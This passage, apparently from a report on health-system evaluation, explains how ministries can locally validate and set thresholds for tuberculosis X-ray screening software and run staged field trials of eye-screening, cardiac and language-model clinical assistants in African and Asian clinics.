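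Accepting a tool requires more evidence. Results from several dissimilar outside hospitals are more reassuring than one excellent result, and the worst of them is more useful to the ministry than the average. Yang and colleagues argue that nobody can ever fully validate a prediction model, because its performance varies with place and time. A reviewer can be fairly confident about a tool that has kept its ranking ability on the same model of machine, in patients with similar symptoms, at several sites where every patient had a laboratory test. Even then, the reviewer cannot tell from the paper file which threshold is right for the district or how often the tool will err on the district's films.

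Before it has any confirmed diagnoses, a ministry can use local records to estimate how many of the district's patients are unlike those the tool learned from. Azizmalayeri and colleagues suggest that developers train a second program to compress each patient's data and rebuild it. The program rebuilds familiar patients' data well and unfamiliar patients' data badly, so the size of the error shows how unusual a patient is. The developer could send this program to the ministry without sharing any patient records. The method was tested on tables of clinical data, so it might work less well on X-rays. It also wouldn't show whether the tool gets the unusual patients wrong.

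The reviewer can work out which of the remaining unknowns would do the most harm. Suppose 5% of people with a cough in the district have tuberculosis, and the laboratory can do 150 confirmatory tests for every 1,000 people screened. If the software has the 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity the company reports, it flags 45 people with tuberculosis and 95 without it. The laboratory can test all 140 and finds 45 cases.

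If sensitivity in the district is 80%, the laboratory finds 40 cases, five fewer. If specificity is 80% instead, the software flags 45 ill people and 190 well ones. The laboratory can test only 150 of these 235, and if it takes them in no particular order it finds about 29 cases, 16 fewer. In this district, a ten-point error in specificity leads to about three times as many additional missed patients as the same error in sensitivity. Specificity is also easier to check, because 200 local people with a cough would include about 190 without tuberculosis and only ten with it.

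## Retesting the tool on local patients and setting its threshold

By giving X-rays and sputum tests to 200 local people with a cough, a clinic can estimate the software's specificity to within about six percentage points if it is near 80%. But only about ten of them will have tuberculosis, and if the software flags nine of those ten, its sensitivity could be anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%. Most of the work of local revalidation is therefore finding enough people with tuberculosis.

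The district can first run the software on stored X-rays, then run it on current patients without using the results in their care, choose a threshold, correct the predicted risks or have the tool retrained if necessary, and repeat these steps when the software changes. Tuberculosis programmes, which call the software computer-aided detection (CAD), have an unusually detailed procedure for this.

### What WHO has already settled

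WHO (2021) advised that programmes screening people aged 15 and over may use the software "in place of human readers". The recommendation was conditional, so programmes need not follow it, and WHO rated the certainty of the evidence as low. WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale* lists three independent evaluations of three products, using X-rays that had not been available to the developers for training. The guideline panel, which did not know the brand names, compared each product's specificity at a threshold that caught 90% of cases with that of people reading the same films. The results overlapped so much that the panel saw little difference. Some members thought this understated the software's value, because many clinics rely on staff less skilled than the readers in those studies. The panel also considered the software's inability to detect other lung diseases a drawback.

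New versions and brands followed, so in 2024 WHO invited manufacturers to submit their products. FIND, a non-profit organisation in Geneva, tested them on its own collection of X-rays. In June 2025, WHO announced that six products met its standards, as EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025) reports. WHO's *Use of computer-aided detection software for tuberculosis screening* (2025) gives separate results for screening in the community and in health facilities.

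A district that picks one of the six products can be fairly sure that it ranks X-rays sensibly. The district still needs a threshold, and WHO expects each programme to find its own.

### Testing on stored X-rays

The cheapest step is to collect X-rays from local patients whose diagnosis a laboratory has confirmed or ruled out, run the software on them and compare its results with the laboratory's. WHO's 2021 toolkit, *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters*, advises using each patient's earliest X-ray on file, taken at the first examination. Later films may show disease that treatment has already changed.

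The toolkit is written for programmes that have already decided to use the software, so it leaves out any comparison with human readers. Because the district has not decided, it should also record what its clinical officers wrote about each film at the time. This takes almost no extra effort and shows whether the software improves on present care.

A program's measured accuracy can depend heavily on which films are used to test it. In South Africa, a backlog of compensation claims from former gold miners led researchers to test four commercial programs on X-rays for silicosis, a lung disease caused by dust, and tuberculosis. On carefully selected films, the best program had a sensitivity and a specificity of 98.2%. On unselected films from field screening, judged against different experts' readings, the same program had a sensitivity of 90.1% and a specificity of 80.3%. If 280 of 1,000 films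 showed disease, the first result would mean 5 missed cases and 13 false alarms, and the second 28 missed cases and 142 false alarms. Fewer than 2% of the silicosis and tuberculosis claims came from women, so neither test could have shown much about how the software reads women's films.

The district should therefore take films in the order they arrived, including blurred ones. It should stop if the software fails to read many of them, if its AUC is far below the published figure, or if it does no better than the clinical officers. Ethics review of this step can be light. In the 2026 Manila study described below, two ethics boards exempted the analysis of stored routine data.

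### How many patients the test needs

The number of confirmed cases depends on the expected sensitivity and on the margin of error the district will accept:

cases needed = 1.96² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ margin²

The 1.96 gives the usual 95% confidence. For an expected sensitivity near 90% and a margin of 5 points, the formula gives 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.05², or 138.3, so the district needs 139 cases. The toolkit rounds down to 138. At an expected sensitivity of 80% the district needs 246 cases, and at 70% it needs 323.

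Where 2% of people have tuberculosis, finding 139 cases means testing about 6,950 people. The toolkit prices a rapid molecular sputum test at $13 and uses an example in which a site does ten a day, 20 days a month. On those figures, the totals at a single site would be:

| Share of people with tuberculosis | People to test | Cost of tests | Months needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 27,800 | $361,400 | 139 |
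| 2% | 6,950 | $90,350 | 35 |
| 10% | 1,390 | $18,070 | 7 |
| 20% | 695 | $9,035 | 3.5 |

Recruiting only people who are likely to be ill makes the study smaller, but it can overstate the software's sensitivity. Suppose 200 of 10,000 villagers have tuberculosis, 140 with symptoms and 60 without, and 1,500 villagers have symptoms in all. A study that tests only people with symptoms finds the 139 cases it needs among about 1,500 people instead of 6,950. But if the software catches 90% of the cases with symptoms and 60% of those without, the study would report a sensitivity of 90%, while the true figure for the village is 162 out of 200, or 81%.

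This problem is probably common in community screening. *Clinical evaluation of computer-aided digital x-ray detection of pulmonary tuberculosis* (Scott, Perumal and colleagues, 2025) pooled five screening projects in South African communities to test version 7 of CAD4TB, a widely used Dutch program. Of the 501 people with confirmed tuberculosis, 57% had no symptoms. The program's AUC was 0.85 in people with symptoms and 0.79 in people without.

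Testing only suspicious cases also distorts specificity, usually making it look lower than it is. Lesotho's 2019 national tuberculosis survey took sputum only from people with symptoms or an abnormal X-ray. Vanobberghen, Keter and colleagues (2024) used the survey to find a threshold for CAD4TB in *Computer-aided detection thresholds for digital chest radiography interpretation in tuberculosis diagnostic algorithms*. Of 17,070 people, 5,214 had a clear laboratory result, and 142 of these had tuberculosis. At a threshold of 13, specificity was 55% among the people with results. When the team counted everyone else as free of tuberculosis, it rose to 74%, because most of the people without results had healthy-looking X-rays. A ministry that planned village screening on the 55% figure would budget for 45 false alarms per 100 people without tuberculosis, when it would get about 26.

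Counting untested people as healthy also introduces a slight error, since a few of them will be ill. Vanobberghen and colleagues tried six ways of handling the missing test results and concluded that this assumption overstated sensitivity by at most about four percentage points. That error is small enough to accept in order to use an existing survey.

The toolkit also allows a smaller study of about 280 people, which compares known cases from clinic records with a similar number of people without the disease. This design suits a hospital that will use the software on patients like those in its records. For village screening, it will overstate the software's accuracy, because clinic cases are sicker than those screening would find. A comparison group of 139 is also small, and estimates a specificity of 70% only to within about eight percentage points.

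A compromise is to X-ray everyone, do sputum tests on all the likely cases and a random tenth of the rest, and count each person in that tenth as ten people. In the village example, this takes 2,350 sputum tests instead of 10,000. The estimate is unbiased but rough, because the random tenth would include only about six of the 60 people with silent disease.

### Running the software silently

Testing the software on stored films cannot show whether it will work on an ordinary day. The first thing to check in a silent run, with the results hidden from clinicians, is whether the scores arrive at all. Stop TB Partnership's *Screening and Triage for TB using Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) Technology*, a guide from a body hosted by the United Nations, describes a project in two Zambian clinics where lost internet connections left gaps in the record of scores. The X-ray laptop also crashed when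 staff installed a web browser on it, and the equipment had to go back to Japan for recalibration.

Silent running also gives a reliable estimate of the workload. After 1,000 patients, which takes two months at 25 X-rays a day, the district would know the share flagged to within about three percentage points. If that share is very different from the share flagged among the stored films, the patients or the machine have changed, or the stored films were a poor sample. A sudden jump in the share flagged after an engineer's visit suggests a problem with the machine's settings.

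Hiding the software's scores from clinicians during local testing raises an ethical problem, because a clinician may send home a patient with a very high score. Hiding the score is defensible while nobody knows how accurate it is on local patients, but hiding a laboratory result would not be. A study nurse outside the consultation can order sputum tests for everyone above a low provisional threshold and for a random share of those below it, then immediately tell the clinician about any positive result without revealing the score.

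Testing some people below the threshold is also the only direct way to see what the software misses. Suppose it flags 300 of the 1,000 patients, and the nurse tests a random 140 of the other 700. One positive result among the 140 would suggest about five missed cases among the 700. The true number could be as high as 27, but without these tests the district would have no estimate. If the district cannot afford the tests, silent running measures only workload and faults, and a few weeks of it are enough.

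### Choosing the threshold

Suppose a programme will screen 10,000 people, of whom 200 have tuberculosis, and can afford 1,000 confirmatory tests. In local testing, a low threshold gave 85% sensitivity and 70% specificity, and a high threshold gave 70% sensitivity and 92% specificity.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people flagged | 170 | 140 |
| Well people flagged | 2,940 | 784 |
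| All people flagged | 3,110 | 924 |
| Cases found with 1,000 tests | about 55 | 140 |
| Cases found with unlimited tests | 170 | 140 |

At the low threshold, the programme can test fewer than a third of the people it flags. If it tests them in no particular order, it finds about 55 cases, while the high threshold, which looks worse, finds 140. Testing everyone flagged at the low threshold would take 2,186 more tests than the high threshold needs. Those tests would cost about $28,400 and find 30 more cases, or roughly $950 per extra case. The programme could instead test the people with the highest scores first, which would find at least 140 cases at either threshold. But people would then have to wait until everyone had been X-rayed, and a team in a van usually has to decide on the spot.

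The number of tests available limits how low a clinic can set the threshold. Médecins sans Frontières and Manila's health department screened people for TB from a truck in Tondo, a crowded and very poor district. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes how they set the threshold. The laboratory could take 30 samples a day from the X-ray screening, and the truck saw up to 87 people a day, so the software could refer at most 35%. Before the software arrived, radiologists on the truck had referred 224 of 641 people, also 35%. The team ran those 641 stored X-rays through the software, CAD4TB, and found that the 224th highest score was 27. They started with a slightly lower threshold of 25 to miss fewer people.

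After two weeks, the software was referring 37.5% of people, and the team raised the threshold to 28. Eight months later, the team reviewed 473 samples from people scoring 28 to 31 and found that only seven were positive. A threshold of 32 would have avoided 402 tests and missed those seven cases, about 2% of the 340 found by then, so the team adopted it. Carnimeo and colleagues calculate that the manufacturer's recommended threshold of 60 would have missed 88 of the 340. Over the year, the project screened 14,739 people and found 633 cases.

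The method is quick and sensible, but it has two weaknesses. Referring the same share of people as the radiologists does not mean referring the same people. Staff also tested few people below the threshold, mainly those with symptoms, so the 340 cases leave out most of whatever the software missed. About 5,400 people scored below 28 in those eight months. If one in 200 of them had tuberculosis, that would be 27 more cases, nearly four times the number the team accepted missing. Carnimeo and colleagues report sensitivities of 96% and 97%, but only among people who scored above the threshold, so a ministry should not compare these figures with sensitivities from other studies.

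Stop TB Partnership describes a more formal version of this approach, developed with researchers at Google. The programme starts from a published or recommended threshold and sets a goal, such as 90% sensitivity or 70% fewer tests. It tests a sample of people, adjusts the threshold, adds a new sample to the old one, and repeats until it reaches the goal. A programme that only wants to control its spending can test just the people above the threshold, but one that aims for a given sensitivity also has to test people below it.

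The guide also describes a looser method, in which staff change the threshold when something looks wrong. It suggests lowering it by 5 to 10 points on a 100-point scale if they keep finding tuberculosis in people with low scores. Steps of that size can be crude. In Manila, raising the threshold from 28 to 38 would have missed another 21 known cases. The guide generally does not recommend choosing a threshold once and never changing it.

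### Why a threshold from elsewhere may fail

Published thresholds for the same version of CAD4TB show how badly a borrowed number can fail:

| Place and people | Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh, screening centres, 98% with symptoms | 50 | 90% | 73% |
| South Africa, one community study | 20 | 81% | 57% |
| Lesotho, national survey | 13 | 90% | 74% |
| South Africa, five pooled community studies | 5 | 90% | 45% |

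In the pooled South African data, the tool caught only 62% of cases at a threshold of 50. The manufacturer's recommended threshold for this version is uncertain, since Scott and colleagues give it as 50 and Carnimeo and colleagues give it as 60.

Some of the variation comes from how researchers treated untested people. Specificity looks far higher in Lesotho than in the pooled South African studies, but the Lesotho team counted untested people as healthy, whereas Scott and colleagues included only people with laboratory results. Among tested people in Lesotho, a threshold of 9 gave 90% sensitivity and 48% specificity, close to the South African result. The two countries may therefore need similar thresholds, while clinics in Bangladesh need a very different one.

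Thresholds do not carry over between products either. In a Bangladeshi study cited in the Stop TB guide, CAD4TB detected 85% of cases at a threshold of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, while InferRead DR Chest detected the same share at 0.45. A more useful comparison for a buyer is the share of cases each product detects with the number of confirmatory tests the programme can afford. With 75% fewer confirmatory tests, CAD4TB still detected 79.7% of cases and InferRead 69.3%.

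Choosing a threshold by cost per case found favours settings that miss people with the disease. Scott and colleagues modelled 10,000 people, 100 of them with tuberculosis, and counted the costs of testing and treatment.

| Who gets a sputum test | Cases found | Total cost | Cost per extra case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores above 50 | 40 | $89,086 | – |
| Scores above 24 | 50 | $145,636 | about $5,700 |
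| Scores above 5 | 59 | $220,036 | about $8,300 |
| Everyone | 65 | $305,338 | about $14,200 |

The threshold of 50 is cheapest per case, at about $2,200, but it misses 60 of the 100. The last column, which compares each row with the one above it, is a better guide to whether the ministry should spend more. The model leaves out the people whom undiagnosed patients infect, and counting them would strengthen the argument for low thresholds. In a smaller group, 44 people were probably infectious. The software flagged all of them at a threshold of 5 and 41 of them at a threshold of 17.

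A single threshold can also be unfair to some patients. In the pooled South African data, the AUC was 0.76 in people with HIV and 0.85 in those without, and the software also did worse in people over 55 and people who had previously had tuberculosis. In Lesotho, sensitivity was lower for women than for men, by as much as 30 percentage points at some thresholds. A programme can set a separate threshold for each group, but it then needs a separate sample for each. It may be simpler to give sputum tests to people with HIV whatever the software's score, as the Manila project did for anybody with symptoms.

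If the tool catches no more cases than current care at any threshold the laboratory can handle, the district should stop. It can buy more tests, try another product or spend the money on something else.

### Correcting predicted risks and retraining

Moving the threshold is enough if a tool only flags people, but any percentage it gives clinicians must also be accurate. Suppose a program predicts, on average, that 12% of ward patients will become critically ill, but only 4% of 500 local patients do. The district can correct the predictions by multiplying each patient's predicted odds by about 0.3, which is the odds of 4 to 96 divided by the odds of 12 to 88. A predicted risk of 30% then becomes about 12%. The correction is approximate because the sample has only 20 critically ill patients, so the local rate could be anywhere from about 2.5% to 6%.

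This correction assumes that the tool is wrong by the same factor for everybody. To check, the district can group patients by predicted risk and compare the predicted and observed rates in each group. If the predictions are about right for low-risk patients but three times too high for high-risk ones, a single factor will make the predictions worse for some groups, so the correction has to vary with predicted risk.

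A tuberculosis score is not a patient's percentage chance of having the disease. In Manila, 1.5% of tested people who scored 28 to 31 had tuberculosis, as did 39% of those who scored 60 or more. A programme that wants to tell patients their risk has to build its own table of scores and test results.

Neither correction helps if the tool ranks patients badly, as the COVID-19 tool did in Hanoi. Such a tool has to be retrained on local cases, and usually only the company can retrain a commercial product. The district then needs two separate sets of confirmed cases, one for retraining and one for testing, because testing the tool on the films used to retrain it would overstate its accuracy. Retraining also produces a new version, which has to be run on the stored films again.

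### When the software changes

The evidence behind WHO's 2021 recommendation came from version 6 of CAD4TB, and the studies in Lesotho, South Africa and Manila used version 7. Experts told the Manila team that the newer version would probably need a lower threshold. Even if an update improves the tool, keeping the old threshold can lead clinics to refer far too many people or too few.

A district that has kept its test films and laboratory results can recheck an updated tool cheaply. It can run the old and new versions on the same films, 139 from people with tuberculosis and 323 from people without, and see which people each version flags. Because the films are the same, any difference comes from the software. The company should never receive these films, or it might train on them. The contract should require the company to give notice of updates and let the district keep the old version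 until it has finished the check.

The films also go out of date. A hospital that replaces its X-ray machine needs some new films, even if the software has stayed the same.

### Every site, one central test, or continuous checks

The cost of a full study in every district is hard to justify. In forty districts where 2% of people have tuberculosis, full studies would need 278,000 sputum tests at a cost of about $3.6 million. Under agreements announced by the Clinton Health Access Initiative (2026), the software costs $7,500 per X-ray unit for three years, or $300,000 for forty units. A ministry would spend twelve times as much checking the software as using it, and some of that money could treat patients. The best argument for studying every district is the differences in threshold described above. The toolkit asks for separate studies where the patients or conditions differ a lot, for example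 between a city hospital and a rural village campaign.

FIND can test competing products on the same X-rays, which no single district could afford to do. Arentz and Ruhwald (2025) describe its X-ray collections in *FIND Validation Platform chest radiography datasets for independent CAD evaluation in tuberculosis*. Central testing also saves dozens of ministries from each having to discover a bad product's faults. But it can't show which threshold a district should use or how the district's own X-ray machine affects the scores. Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection*, a review with a co-author at WHO, that central testing does not replace short local studies.

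Continuous checking is attractive because patients, machines and software all change, but evidence builds up slowly. A clinic that screens 500 people a month, 2% of them ill, sees ten cases a month and would need 14 months to reach 139 cases, even if it tested everyone. If the threshold is badly wrong, patients bear the consequences in the meantime.

These policies work better together. A ministry can start with products that have passed the central test and then run one shared study for each kind of use, such as village screening or hospital clinics. The toolkit allows several sites to share a study if their patients and conditions are alike. At ten tests a day, a single district would need almost three years to test the 6,950 people. Forty districts testing 174 people each at the same rate would finish in about a month and spend $90,000 in total.

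The software could do badly in one district even if its average over forty districts is good. But 174 people in each district are enough to estimate the share flagged there to within about seven percentage points, and any district where that share is far from the others can run its own larger study. After that, each site needs only to check a small random sample of people below the threshold and retest the software at each new version. This seems the most sensible policy for tuberculosis software, though it relies on the districts being fairly similar, which nobody will know until the first results come in.

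### Whether retesting costs lives

The harm from waiting depends on how long a study takes. The toolkit's example study, with 1,600 people at two sites, takes four months. The Manila project found about 53 cases a month, so a four-month wait there would have delayed about 210 diagnoses.

A wrong threshold also leads to deaths, but more slowly than a delay in starting does. At the manufacturer's setting, the tool would have missed about a quarter of the cases found in Manila, so it would have taken roughly 15 months to miss as many diagnoses as a four-month delay. If a ministry had to choose between waiting four months and starting at once with a poor threshold that it would correct within a year, it should start at once.

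But a clinic rarely has to choose between testing the software on local patients and starting to use it promptly. The toolkit suggests that countries planning to buy the software begin collecting X-rays and laboratory results beforehand, so that the test on stored films can start as soon as the software arrives. Manila began using the software within weeks, at a deliberately low threshold, and adjusted the threshold while finding patients.

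People who take part in the study also lose nothing by it, because they all get a sputum test whatever the software's score. In a study of 6,950 people, those tests would find nearly all of the 139 with tuberculosis, while software with 90% sensitivity would find 125. People in districts outside the study have to wait, which is a good reason to include as many districts as possible.

A clinic can reasonably start using tuberculosis software before its local results are in, under three conditions. The product should have passed an independent test on chest X-rays from similar countries. People the software flags should have a laboratory test before treatment, so that a false alarm leads to a sputum test and some worry rather than months of unnecessary drugs. People with symptoms should still get the tests they would have had without the software, so that they don't lose care because of a low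 score.

An assistant that recommends drugs or tells a clinician that a patient can safely go home often has no such check after it. If the assistant is wrong, the patient may take the wrong medicine that afternoon, so a ministry cannot use the speed of the Manila project to justify skipping the local test.

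## Trying the tool in working clinics

A local retest shows how often the software is right about local patients, but patients can still drop out of care before or after the software reads their images.

Suppose 100 people with sight-threatening eye disease come for screening. If staff get a usable photograph from 80 of them, the software flags 90% of those 80, and half of the people flagged go to hospital, then 36 will see a doctor. New software that flags 95% would raise this to 38. Persuading 60% of flagged people to go, instead of half, would raise it to about 43. A retest on stored images measures only the share of cases the software flags, which often needs the least improvement.

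### Eye screening in Thailand, Rwanda and Tanzania

Diabetic retinopathy, damage that diabetes causes to the blood vessels at the back of the eye, can eventually cause blindness. Software that finds this damage in photographs was among the first medical AI to look ready for use. In 2016, one program reached an AUC of 0.991 on stored images, according to the trade magazine Retinal Physician.

Google took its version to Thailand, where nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to specialists, who could take weeks to reply. Google researchers watched nurses use the software in eleven clinics in 2018 and 2019, and published their observations in 2020. In the first six months, the software rejected 21% of 1,838 images, often because nurses had taken them in rooms they could not darken. The developers had set a high standard for image quality to prevent unreliable grades. Patients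 whose photographs were too dim, many of whom probably had healthy eyes, had to travel to a hospital on another day, so some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study. Each upload took a minute or more on a slow connection, and when one clinic lost its internet for two hours, it screened about 100 people that day instead of 200.

The software itself was accurate. A Thai team working with Google followed 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites and reported in 2022 that the software caught 91.4% of people with sight-threatening disease, compared with 84.8% for retina specialists reading the same photographs. Specificity was about 95% for both.

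Image quality is still a problem. *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2025 Thai study of ARDA, Google's eye software, in which 58.3% of images were ungradable. Staff did not use drops to widen patients' pupils for the first three months, but did from April. Two American studies in the same review had 29% and 35% ungradable images, so the problem is not limited to poorer countries. A clinic can measure its own rate in a week or two before signing a contract.

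The RAIDERS trial in Rwanda tested whether a faster result gets more people to the eye clinic. Four facilities screened 827 people with diabetes, and the software flagged 275. The researchers told half of these people their result at once and the others three to five days later, after a person had graded the photographs. Leigh and colleagues report that 51.5% of the first group and 39.6% of the second went to the eye clinic, a difference that was barely statistically significant. The first group also went sooner, according to *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*. The gain is useful because it needs no extra specialists, but nearly half of the people who got an immediate result still did not go.

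Only people the software had flagged could enter RAIDERS, so the trial could not count people the software wrongly cleared. *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania* describes a larger trial without this weakness. It randomly assigns 2,364 people to AI screening or the usual service, in which people get their results by phone after two to four weeks. The trial counts how many of those who truly need referral reach the eye clinic, so missed cases count against the software.

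### Heart screening in Nigeria

Some women develop a weak heart muscle late in pregnancy or after giving birth. Nigeria has the highest reported rate, about one in 100 deliveries, and the symptoms are easy to mistake for those of a normal pregnancy. *Artificial intelligence guided screening for cardiomyopathies in an obstetric population* (Adedinsewo, Morales-Lara and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of a digital stethoscope with software designed to detect this weakness. The trial, SPEC-AI Nigeria, assigned 1,232 pregnant women and new mothers at six hospitals to screening or usual care. The condition was found in 24 of 587 screened women (4.1%) and 12 of 608 women given usual care (2.0%), or one extra case for every 47 women screened.

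Some of that gain may come from the ultrasound heart scans rather than the software. Every screened woman had a scan at the start, but the others had one only if their doctor asked for it, and some may have gone without because of the cost. A clinic that bought the stethoscope but charged for the scan would probably find fewer cases. The stethoscope flagged 122 of the 580 women with usable recordings, and 22 of the 122 had the condition. In a rural clinic, this would mean sending about one woman in five to a distant hospital for a scan. Each hospital in the trial had at least two cardiologists, in a country with about 450 for 213 million people.

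The trial also recorded more deaths among the screened women, 12 against 3. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance alone, although Adedinsewo and colleagues compared many outcomes and there were only 15 deaths. Seven of the 12 deaths appeared unrelated to the heart. The study teams may have heard about more deaths among the screened women because they knew them better. Nigeria has no national death registry, and the teams learned of nine of the 15 deaths by telephone. This explanation seems more likely than harm from a stethoscope, but the trial cannot settle the question. A ministry planning a similar study should pay for the same follow-up calls in both groups, because otherwise it may be unable to tell whether its tool caused deaths.

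### A small pilot under supervision

These trials suggest doing field tests in stages, each large enough to catch the faults that would make the next stage unsafe or pointless.

| Stage | Who takes part | What it can show | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised pilot | A few hundred patients, with a doctor checking every plan | Dangerous advice, unusable images, slow connections | More harmful advice than the clinic agreed to accept |
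| Stepped introduction | Some clinics or clinicians first, in random order | Whether staff use it, and whether their decisions change | Staff ignore it, or visits become too long |
| Randomised trial | Thousands of patients | Whether patients do better | Harm, or a benefit too small to pay for |

A ministry can run the last two stages together for tuberculosis software that has passed a local retest, by introducing it in half its districts and comparing them with the rest. An assistant that advises on treatment needs all three stages, even though such assistants can score very well before they are tried in clinics. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (2026), language models outscored Rwandan clinicians.

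*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers examined 660 patients and wrote a plan for each. A language model then commented on the plan, and the worker could revise it. A doctor examined and treated every patient without relying on either version, and later rated both, not knowing which one had been written with the model's help.

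The health workers liked the assistant. They said it helped them provide better care for 95% of patients, and they changed their prescriptions for 54%. But the doctors who had examined the patients found an error in 64% of the original plans, and that share fell by less than one percentage point in the revised plans. With the model's advice, health workers ordered fewer needless malaria tests but more needless tests for anaemia and urinary infections, and they missed about as many cases as before.

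University doctors who read the notes of 59 of these patients found an error rate 16 percentage points lower in the revised plans. The doctors on site found a difference of under four points for the same patients, which could be chance. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with high blood pressure. The university doctors may have understood the long-term risks better, or the doctors on site may have known that these patients would not keep up the treatment. Either way, a pilot that only reviews notes can overstate what an assistant does for patients.

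The pilot also gives a reason to doubt the usual safeguard of having a person decide whether to follow the advice. The health workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plans closer to the doctor's.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* reports that the quality team at Penda Health, the Nairobi clinic network, reviewed 100 randomly chosen uses of Penda's first assistant and found no unsafe advice. The 7.8% figure for harmful advice comes from a later review by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, in which a panel of physicians went through 1,469 records from July to September 2024. If that were the true rate, a check of 100 cases would almost certainly have found some harmful advice. Penda's team was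 probably more lenient than the panel, so a pilot should use reviewers who do not work for the clinic.

Some of the errors were local and would not be revealed by American exam questions. The model interpreted "FGC" as female genital circumcision, but Kenyan clinicians use it to mean "fair general condition". It also treated an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although that is normal at Nairobi's altitude.

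Clinicians adopted 67 harmful recommendations at least in part, but were much less ready to accept help with their own errors. The panel had safety concerns about 547 of the original notes, and the assistant's advice led clinicians to reduce the risk in only 118 of them. The advice still reduced more risks than it added, but the gain was much smaller than its quality would suggest, since the panel found that 99% of it followed local guidelines.

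### Introducing it in steps

Clinicians used the first assistant in only about 60% of visits, because they had to stop and ask it for advice. Penda rebuilt it to run in the background. The new version checks each part of the record as the clinician finishes it and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a message that the clinician must acknowledge but doesn't have to follow.

Between January and April 2025, Penda gave this version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics and compared 39,849 visits. During the first month, which was a practice period, the advice came too slowly to be useful when many clinicians were working at once. Earlier testing had missed this fault. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicines. That month, clinicians with the assistant left red warnings unresolved nearly as often as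 clinicians without it, who could not see the warnings.

Penda then made the system faster, appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to coach the others, and showed clinicians how their response to warnings compared with their peers'. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell to about 20%, compared with 40% in the other group. In the practice month, treatment errors were 4% less common with the assistant, a difference that could have been due to chance. After the coaching began, treatment errors were 13% less common and diagnostic errors 16% less common.

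These figures come from 108 physicians who rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the assistant. They imply that treatment errors fell from roughly 57% of visits to 50%, or one fewer for every 14 visits, which is a large effect for ordinary visits in busy clinics. But two physicians reading the same notes often disagreed about whether there was an error. The assistant also prompted clinicians to write longer notes, and a fuller note can make the same care look better. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

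Patients reported almost the same results in both groups. When Penda phoned eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those seen with the assistant said they were no better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60% of patients did not answer. Patients' reports are also an imperfect guide to the quality of care. Patients given inappropriate medicines were less likely to look for treatment elsewhere than those given only appropriate ones (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they left with the drugs they wanted.

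### The randomised trial

The better notes justified a trial of patient outcomes. Agweyu and colleagues followed the patients of their 103 clinical officers for 14 days. About half of the officers had the assistant. The main outcome was treatment failure, which included coming back with the same symptoms, an unplanned hospital visit, a missed diagnosis and death. Six Kenyan family physicians decided which cases counted as failures, without knowing who had treated the patient.

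Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) seen with the assistant and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) seen without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the assistant (odds ratio 0.77). The 95% range ran from 0.55, a large benefit, to 1.08, a slight harm, so the trial did not show that the assistant helped. The best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more.

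The notes improved again. The odds that reviewers found the treatment plan appropriate were 71% higher with the assistant. The physician panel judged 4.2% of the red warnings it reviewed unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 20% of the reviewed cases and ignored it in 23%, and the panel thought their response unjustified in 72%. But some more concrete measures of care barely changed. Among patients with a fever, 76% received antibiotics with the assistant and 79% without, and the assistant did not increase diagnosis or treatment of high blood pressure.

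Part of the reason is that most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does, as Alastair Denniston, one of the investigators, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. This is reasonable, but it would also be consistent with an assistant that improves the notes and little else.

### Why the raw and adjusted figures differ

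The raw figures slightly favour working without the assistant, while the adjusted ones favour using it. The likeliest reason is that the two groups saw their patients in different clinics. The clinic in Zimmerman, a Nairobi neighbourhood, supplied 1,088 patients to the assistant group and 401 to the other. In Pipeline it was 90 against 585, and in Kawangware 329 against 24. If failures are more common in some clinics than others, the raw totals partly compare neighbourhoods. An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result:

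| Treatment failures | With the assistant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

The assistant cuts failures by a quarter in each clinic, but it looks worse in the combined figures because most of its patients came from the clinic where failures are common.

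The adjusted figure therefore deserves more weight. It still depends on a statistical model and on about six clinical officers per clinic, so one unusually careful or careless officer could noticeably change a clinic's result. Agweyu and colleagues add that the estimates favoured the assistant in 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is less impressive than it sounds because their method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average of all of them. Assigning clinicians separately within each clinic, as Penda did in its earlier rollout, would have avoided much of the problem.

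### Why rare harms need so many patients

The number of patients a trial needs depends on how common the outcome is and how much the tool might change it. For the usual standards (a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), it is roughly:

patients per group = 7.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

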